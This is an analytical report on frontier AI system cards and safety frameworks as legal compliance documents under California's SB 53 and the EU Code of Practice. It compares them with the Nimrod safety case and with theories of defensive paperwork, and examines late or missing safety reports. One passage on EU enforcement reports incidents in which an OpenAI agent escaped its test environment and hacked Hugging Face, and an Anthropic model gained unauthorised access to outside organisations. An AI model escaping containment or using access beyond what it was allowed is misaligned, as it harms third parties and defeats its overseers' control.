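# Critiques of Frontier AI System Cards and Safety Framework Reports as Compliance Documents

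## What system cards and safety frameworks are, and what the law asks of them

A system card is the document an AI developer publishes about one model, covering the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is the developer's standing policy for evaluating its models for severe risks, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and for responding when a model is dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others began publishing both voluntarily, but California and the European Union have since made much of this practice a legal requirement. Critics charge that the documents appear late, omit information readers need to check them, set thresholds that don't affect decisions and repeat stock text. If the charges are true, some of these practices break the law and others are legal, depending on the exact terms of the laws.

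### The three documents

A system card makes little sense without a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Most are based on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer has to add stronger safeguards.

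OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR examined in December 2025, is a fairly typical example. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering process on connected equipment with no human involved. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model must also have safeguards during development.

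Developers determine whether a model has reached such a level by running dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. The results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use to draw out what the model can do. If testers put little effort into elicitation, the model will look safer than it is.

The system card reports the outcome. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that, before it added safeguards, models like deep research, its tool for long web investigations, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats." Giving novices that help is OpenAI's High threshold, so the statement means the models were close to reaching it. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same period, illustrates the testing behind such a statement. According to METR,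 Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions. A card usually covers other topics too, such as bias and the model's resistance to users who try to trick it.

A framework report applies a developer's safety framework to one model and states the conclusion. Some developers include it in the system card, while Google DeepMind publishes it separately. The company's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro states how the model compares with the "critical capability level" in each risk area of its framework.

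### How the practice arose

System cards grew out of a proposal about fairness. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, suggested that anyone releasing a trained model attach a short sheet giving its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. By March 2023, when OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, the format had grown to dozens of pages and the subject had widened to include chemical weapons, cyberattacks and whether the model could acquire resources on its own.

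In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to publish a report with every significant new model, including the safety evaluations, the limits on appropriate use and the results of adversarial testing. This promise covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and nobody could enforce it.

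Sixteen companies went further in May 2024 by agreeing to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their reasons whenever their approach changed, and to be transparent about the whole process except where that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

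By December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not on the list, and outside trackers have scored in more detail how well companies kept their commitments. When legislators took up the subject, the frameworks were recognizably the same kind of document but hardly followed a common standard. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates, but only nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities in testing.

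### What SB 53 requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. In its findings, the legislature called the publication of frameworks an "industry best practice" and complained that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

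SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which California defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A system card that leaves out bias or privacy may be a poor card, but it does not breach these provisions.

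The central duty is the framework. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects:

- use of national and international standards and industry best practice
- thresholds for identifying models that could pose a catastrophic risk
- mitigations based on the results of those assessments
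- review of both before deployment or extensive internal use
- assessment by third parties
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight

"Approaches" is a weak verb, and it matters. The company has to describe its thresholds, but SB 53 does not say where any threshold should lie. Nor does it carry over the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot contain. What it does add is "comply with". A developer that breaks a promise in its own framework now breaks the law. (Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate compliance framework for the regulator.)

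The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The statute does not define "material" or require any official to accept the justification.

The law also requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" and any other steps it took under its framework. It may publish all this in a system card, where most readers will find it. The statutory minimum is a small part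 of what a long card usually contains. Because the law requires only summaries, a card that left out sample sizes or elicitation methods could still comply.

A model counts as deployed only when its developer makes it available for a third party to use, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house. For internal use, a large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

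SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

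The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. It covers missing or non-compliant documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that does not publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

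New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its maximum fine rises to $3 million for a repeat violation.

### What the Code of Practice requires, and who gets to read it

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way. Samwald, Bengio and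 colleagues (2025) wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that even adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The Code is much more prescriptive than SB 53. A signatory's framework must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. Every update, material or not, needs a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. At least once a year, the signatory must also assess its own adherence to the framework, including any departures and the reasons for them.

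The signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, which is the Code's version of a framework report. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the signatory to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including safety margins, and to name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must also supply all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, explain how it elicited and scored the model, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let a regulator read what the model wrote instead of relying on the developer's score.

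Signatories do not have to publish the full report. They send it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, and only national security law can justify a redaction. They publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove commercially sensitive material from it. They do not have to publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already gone through the process.

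| | Anyone, under SB 53 | EU AI Office, under the Code | EU public, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text, with explained redactions | Unredacted text within five business days of internal approval | Summary, if necessary for assessing or reducing risk |
| Change to the framework | New text and justification within 30 days, if material | New text with changelog, within five business days | Summary, on the same condition |
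| Report on a new model | Summaries of assessments and results, by deployment | Full Model Report by market release; up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts the company's good faith and has an interim report | High-level summary, on the same condition |
| Raw test material | None | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation, more on request | None |

An outsider may correctly criticize a European summary as thin without knowing anything about the Model Report it summarizes. California, by contrast, does not require developers to file a fuller version of their transparency reports with the state.

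The AI Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while the experts who chaired the drafting had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

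*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption excludes incidents during testing. If they are right, the AI Office has no power over either incident, because both happened during testing.

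### The case for letting developers write the rules

California's design is unusual in that the regulated company chooses its own rules, publishes them, and is then answerable for keeping them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this design as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in bad policy, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious harm. The report argues that because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the state should trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, give public bodies the means to check their claims, and use what it learns to write better rules later.

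Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has similarly argued that a non-prescriptive law suits a fast-changing technology. He also advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, and a third, Michael Chen, works at the California office that receives the developers' filings. Readers should know about these moves, though they do not weaken the reasoning.

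European experience offers some support for the argument. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. The Code's chairs warned in the European Commission text that the threshold might cover hundreds within a few years, although they had drafted the Code for only 5 to 15 companies. Numerical thresholds in statutes become outdated quickly, and California's law has one too. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it.

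The "verify" half of the design looks weak. SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model or order an outside audit. A developer must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully report that none were. Ziosi concedes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The law also gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, because it punishes broken promises but lets each developer decide how much to promise. It is easier for the Attorney General to prove in court that a company broke a commitment to a specific test at a specific threshold than that it failed to provide "appropriate" safeguards.

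## When a safety document is defensive paperwork

A law that lets developers word their own promises may encourage defensive paperwork, meaning risk documents that mainly protect their author from blame or liability rather than inform a decision. People with no bad intentions, who sincerely believe their product is safe, can produce a great deal of it. One of the best-documented examples comes from military aviation.

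### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Fuel had collected in a compartment of the lower fuselage, most likely after an overflow during mid-air refuelling, and a pipe carrying very hot air ignited it. The manufacturers had fitted the pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The compartment had no fire suppression system, and the crew couldn't reach it.

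The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. A safety case is a document that identifies the hazards of a system and argues that they are under control, and regulations of September 2002 required one for British military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's had already started. It lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints, describes most of what went wrong:

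1. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years.
2. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) gave most of the work to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had any part in it, and very few knew the safety case existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a conference of nuclear engineers.
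3. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of them was hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe.
4. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
5. QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
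6. The MOD's project team, which had not read the reports carefully either, then assessed the leftover hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, but this did not prompt anyone to look again. The Review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how the company applied its own procedures. The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009).

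The fatal hazard was already listed in the paperwork and marked as open. The document failed because nobody with the power to modify or ground the aircraft used it to make decisions. The word "defensive" doesn't quite fit Nimrod, though, because the Review blamed "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", which is not quite the same as a company protecting itself from a lawsuit. The clearest example of self-protection came at the handover.

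Haddon-Cave found that the problems went beyond Nimrod, and listed a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and followed the same mechanical format for every aircraft. The people writing them set out to show that a platform was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, while auditors checked the process and ignored the substance. Lord Cullen had heard a similar complaint about railways during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, when a former inspector said that auditors chased "paper trails".

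One of Haddon-Cave's remedies was to have the armed services and their regulator write safety cases instead of the manufacturers, with a large role for front-line crews. System cards fall short of that standard because the manufacturer writes them. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because they also operate their models and know them better than anyone else does, whereas BAE Systems did not fly the Nimrod.

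### Short, false and compulsory documents

When people call a document "paperwork", they are often complaining that it is too long or too short. The Nimrod safety case was far too long, and Haddon-Cave wanted its successors to be "succinct" and "document-lite". A two-page system card that gives the result a customer needs is more useful than 200 pages that give trivial and catastrophic risks equal space.

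A defensive document can also be useless even if every sentence in it is accurate, although the Nimrod safety case did contain many errors. SB 53 bans false and misleading statements but does not ban unhelpful ones.

A safety document that the law requires may or may not be any good. Haddon-Cave thought safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the MOD to keep them but rename them "risk cases". Wilkinson defended Britain's safety case rules against criticism from Professor Leveson, and wrote that complying was neither cheap nor easy and made operators take much more responsibility. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed safety cases in six UK industries and acknowledged the complaint that they encourage a "tick-box" attitude, but still thought safety cases could be useful in healthcare for laying out risks rather than for proving to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

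The same document can also protect its author and help the people who use it. MOD guidance gives several reasons for writing safety cases. One is that written evidence carries more weight in law than verbal testimony, which protects the author. Another is that written records preserve knowledge when staff leave, which helps whoever runs the equipment next. Because a document can serve both purposes, the definition of defensive paperwork needs the word "mainly".

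### Display, self-protection and the courts

Sociologists had described the general pattern decades before Nimrod. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many policies and procedures because society expects respectable organisations to have them, whether or not they help with the work. Following these procedures closely would often get in the way, so organisations "decouple" them from the work, keeping the formal structure on display while staff do the job some other way. Managers make goals vague, turn inspection into ceremony and avoid collecting awkward data. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates.

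Defensive paperwork works best where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. AI safety is more like schooling, because nobody can tell by looking at a model whether it would help someone build a weapon. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper and differ in practice. If they are right, the similarity of the AI companies' frameworks is weak evidence that the companies behave alike.

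They did not regard this as fraud. Staff who believe in the official structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Proving that a company's safety framework is ceremonial therefore would not prove that the company lacks good safety engineers.

Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) applied the theory to AI. If developers decouple their frameworks from their conduct, they should publicise unfavourable changes less than favourable ones. Zhu found that developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The gap is in the predicted direction, but failing to clearly identify about half of their improvements looks more like carelessness than concealment.

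Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied the spread of auditing in Britain and North America, where from the early 1980s it extended beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He subtitled his book *The Audit Society* *Rituals of Verification* because an audit can reassure people simply by taking place. In a later lecture, *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he distinguished the primary risk that a company's accounts are wrong from the secondary risk that the auditor suffers for it. He complained that professions whose job is to manage the first risk were spending more and more of their effort on the second. Each professional who does this is acting reasonably, but Power predicted that collectively they would write reports in "a standardized form with defensive, uninformative wording". The lecture argues from examples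 and does not measure the trend.

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, studied what happens when documents like these reach a court. Employers had responded to American civil rights law by adopting grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) found that these became symbols of compliance, first inside companies and then in the eyes of judges. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined a representative sample of federal employment opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the existence of such procedures without scrutinising them. Some of this may reflect weak cases, in which a judge had little reason to examine the procedures closely. Edelman called the employers' behaviour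 symbolic compliance, and Edelman (2016) described a wider process, "legal endogeneity", in which the practices of regulated companies come to define what the law requires of them.

SB 53 is open to the same process. The "industry best practice" it refers to is largely the practice of the companies it regulates. *Let's Talk* (Krawiec, 2019), a paper on financial regulation, takes from Edelman three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules. California's law leaves "material modification" undefined, there is no good outcome measure for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and the companies can afford lawyers to interpret the rules.

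### Do legal duties make documents vaguer?

These ideas suggest an argument against disclosure laws:

1. A regulator or court can hold a published statement against its author.
2. The author chooses what to state.
3. A vague statement is harder to breach than an exact one.
4. So the content of legally required documents should drift towards the vague.

Each step of this argument is open to objection. SB 53 clearly allows the state to hold a company to its published framework, but its fines may be too small to change how companies write their documents. The European fines are a better reason for caution. Power doubted that liability was the main cause of defensive reporting even among auditors, and thought changing the law would make only a "small dent" in a habit that had become part of their culture. If that is true of AI companies, their documents will become vaguer with or without a statute,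 because the companies fear bad publicity as much as action by the Attorney General.

California lets developers choose the level of detail, while the EU's Code of Practice requires random samples of raw test material, which leave little room for vagueness. The argument therefore implies that a company's Model Report for the EU's AI Office should be more specific than its Californian transparency report. The public can't check this because it doesn't see the Model Reports.

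Vague wording also carries legal risk. A developer that wrote "extensive testing" after a single afternoon's work would risk breaking the ban on misleading statements, though the risk would be small because such a loose phrase is hard to prove misleading. The bigger danger is that somebody else decides what a vague promise meant. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards and there is an accident, a court may judge with hindsight what was appropriate. A cautious lawyer might prefer an exact promise that is easy to keep, such as running one named test before each release. The argument would be better if it predicted *undemanding* documents, of which vague ones are a common kind. Critics who look only for vague words will miss promises that are precise and trivial.

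If written evidence counts for more in court, a developer that expects to be sued has good reason to keep a full record of its tests, but less reason to publish that record.

Finally, candour might benefit developers, because customers, recruits and officials could come to trust a developer that publishes bad news about its own models and discount one that never does. If that trust outweighs the legal risk, documents should become more exact over time. Power gives a counterexample. As university references for students became blander, employers noticed, but they hired consultants to check the candidates instead of rewarding frank referees. Power also thought it irrational for any organisation to change on its own. But AI developers publish for much the same readers every few months, so they have more time to benefit from a reputation for honesty than a university does when it writes a reference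 for a student who is leaving.

The argument seems stronger for promises than for test results, and stronger in California than in Europe. Vague wording in a 2026 document is not enough to confirm it, because many frameworks were vague before any law applied to them. A fair test would compare documents from before and after a law took effect, or a developer's voluntary framework with the one it wrote for the regulator.

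### Four tests

None of these writers offers a way to sort defensive documents from useful ones. The following four tests are an original proposal that draws on their work:

- Did the document come in time to inform a decision?
- Could an outsider contest its conclusion?
- Would the text differ for a different model?
- Does it contain findings that cost its author something?

Whether a system card comes too late depends on the decision the reader has to make. A card published a month after release is too late for anyone who wanted to object to the release, but still useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

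A competent outsider can contest a conclusion only if they have something to dispute, such as a score, a method or the position of a threshold. Developers can withhold details of biological tests that would be dangerous to publish, as long as an outside evaluator can see them and challenge the conclusion.

A reader can compare the text across models by swapping in another model's name and checking whether the entry still reads correctly. Definitions and descriptions of method should stay the same from one card to the next so that readers can compare results, but the results and the reasoning from them should change.

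A finding damaging to the company might involve a delay, a withheld feature, an embarrassing score or an admission that nobody tested something important. This is the easiest of the four to fake, because a company can admit minor faults, and warning that its model is dangerously capable also advertises the model's abilities. Some models may also have few faults to report, so one card without bad news proves little, though ten in a row would be more suspicious.

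The Nimrod safety case does surprisingly well on these tests. BAE Systems and the MOD finished it 18 months before the fire, it covered hazards specific to the aircraft, and anyone who looked could see the damaging finding that 40% of the listed hazards were still open. It fails on contestability because the people best placed to challenge it didn't know it existed. The tests can show whether a document is fit to inform a decision, but finding out whether anyone read it requires other evidence.

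Suppose an invented developer is releasing a model called Heron. Under its safety framework, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it can complete 20 of a fixed set of 40 break-in tasks. A weak system card entry might read:

> We evaluated Heron for cybersecurity risk using a broad range of automated and expert-led tests. Heron improves on earlier models in some areas but does not reach our High threshold. We have put appropriate safeguards in place and will continue to monitor its use.

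A strong one might read:

> From 2 to 13 March we gave Heron 40 break-in tasks on copies of a small company's network, with ten attempts at each. It completed 11, compared with 4 for our previous model. The High level begins at 20 tasks. An outside team with three days' access and better tools got Heron to 16, and expected to get further with more time. We could not rule out that Heron reaches High, so we moved the release from 20 March to 10 April and added the safeguards we require at that level. We did not test Heron against a network with people defending it. We attach the task list and the outside team's report.

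Every sentence of the weak entry could be true, but it has no dates, so a reader can't tell whether the developer finished testing before deciding to release the model. "A broad range" could mean five tasks or 500, and the entry gives no score that a reader could dispute. It could describe almost any model from any company. Its only admission is that Heron is better than earlier models, which does the developer little harm. With one more sentence about outside evaluators, the entry might well satisfy California's requirement for a summary.

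In the strong entry, testing ended a week before the planned release and led the developer to change the date. An outsider could argue that ten attempts were too few, or that a model which reached 16 in three days would have reached 20 in a week. The scores apply only to Heron. The developer lost three weeks of sales. It also admitted that it had not tested Heron against human defenders, which gave its critics something to complain about. It could still have picked flattering tasks, so the task list and the outside team's report matter.

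The strong entry is more than twice as long as the weak one, but one sentence would have conveyed most of its information: "Heron completed 16 of 40 tasks, High begins at 20, and we delayed the release by three weeks." The developer could extend the weak entry to ten pages in the same style and still tell readers less than that sentence does.

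## Reports published after the model is released

A system card published after its model's release comes too late to help anyone who had to make a decision about the model in the meantime. The developer may still have run every test before the launch and taken the results seriously, so a late card is a failure of disclosure but not necessarily of testing.

A system card published on launch day proves that the tests in it were run before the release. If the card appears three weeks later, outsiders can't easily tell whether the tests came before or after the release, and they have to take the developer's word for it unless the card gives the test dates.

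Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The comparison is a little harsh because a developer can withdraw or patch an online model overnight, although the developer can't take back what users have already obtained from it.

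### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Wachter was talking about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google advertised in March 2025 as its most capable model yet. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives a timeline of the case. PauseAI is a campaign group and hardly neutral, but its main dates fit the press reports. Together they show the following sequence:

- 25 March 2025: Google let anyone use "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" for free, and published nothing about safety testing.
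- 2 April: A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it, and that documentation was "forthcoming".
- 3 April: Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered this an "experimental" release.
- 16 April: Google published a six-page card, along with a "Preview" version that PauseAI describes as essentially the same model.
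- 28 April: Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. About eight of those pages covered severe risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).
- Late June: Google published a longer report, three months after the public first got the model.
- Late August: Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust".

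Google denied breaking any promise. The label "experimental" is a poor excuse, because it describes how finished the developer thinks a product is, and the public was already using this one. Google could fairly say that a preview may change before the final version, as this one did in May, and that none of its promises set a firm deadline. Even PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of its Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. It uses the word "explicitly" only for Google's failure to tell reporters whether governments had tested the model.

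To close this gap, the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to publish its reports on a set timetable (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). SB 53 has since gone further by treating any third-party access as deployment, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A free public launch would probably not qualify for that exception.

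Google's claim that it tested the model before releasing it is more important and harder to check. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" when it released the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston also allowed for a more innocent explanation, in which Google had finished the tests but decided to hold back the results until all its users had the model.

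The spokesperson had said that the testing before release included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) uses those terms mostly for routine checks on whether the model breaks content rules, such as those on hate speech or child safety. It summarizes the dangerous capability evaluations separately, without the dates that would show whether Google ran them before the release. Google writes that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, "gave us confidence" that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level. Google may therefore have launched 2.5 Pro based on the older model's results and tested the new one for severe risks afterwards. This is only a suspicion, because the spokesperson's word "including" allows for other tests before the launch.

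Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level, but it reached Google's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. This result doesn't mean that Google should have held the model back, but a company's security staff would have liked to know about it in March. TIME reported that the card had no details of specific evaluations until 28 April.

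Outside testing can also happen after a model's release. In August a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company's models undergo safety checks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. Both statements can be true, but the institute's work can't have informed the decision to launch in March.

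### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI had done much the same thing a few weeks before Google. It launched deep research on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. Subscribers had been using the tool for about three weeks before the public could read the card's warning about novices and biological threats.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for it at all. It told reporters that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's promises, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. There is also a reasonable safety argument for the decision. If a developer has tested a stronger model and found it acceptable, a weaker one probably can't do anything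 worse.

That argument only covers a model's capabilities, though. A less capable model can still have weaker safeguards, and a report on o3 wouldn't reveal that GPT-4.1 was easier to trick. Kahn and Nolan also pointed out that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI's tests had placed below the danger thresholds. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 was still below them.

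SB 53 makes this defence harder to use, because it requires a transparency report for a model above its computing threshold even if the same company sells a better model.

OpenAI was able to publish its safety report for o3 and o4-mini on time. It released the models on 16 April 2025, and the report was out by the next day.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) from xAI has a "last updated" date of 20 August, which is 42 days later. An earlier version may have existed, so 42 days is the longest the delay could have been. A month later, in the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that it had evaluated that model's safety "prior to release". Readers still have to trust xAI about this, but at least it is a clear statement that somebody could later prove false.

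### What counts as a new model

Google said in April 2025 that it would publish a full report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions fine-tuned for tasks such as coding, which can behave quite differently from the original model. A developer that decides for itself what counts as a new model can avoid a late report by not counting a release as new.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer reasoning about a problem. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the Midas Project, a group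 that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published new evaluations for the update. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google said that the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new model had first appeared the week before, in Deep Think. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first answer. Gallagher concludes that users seem to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation.

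In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google explains how it decides when to test again. For each critical capability level, it sets an "alert threshold" well below that level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level, so it doesn't need to repeat every test for every version. It also tests again after "exceptional capability jumps".

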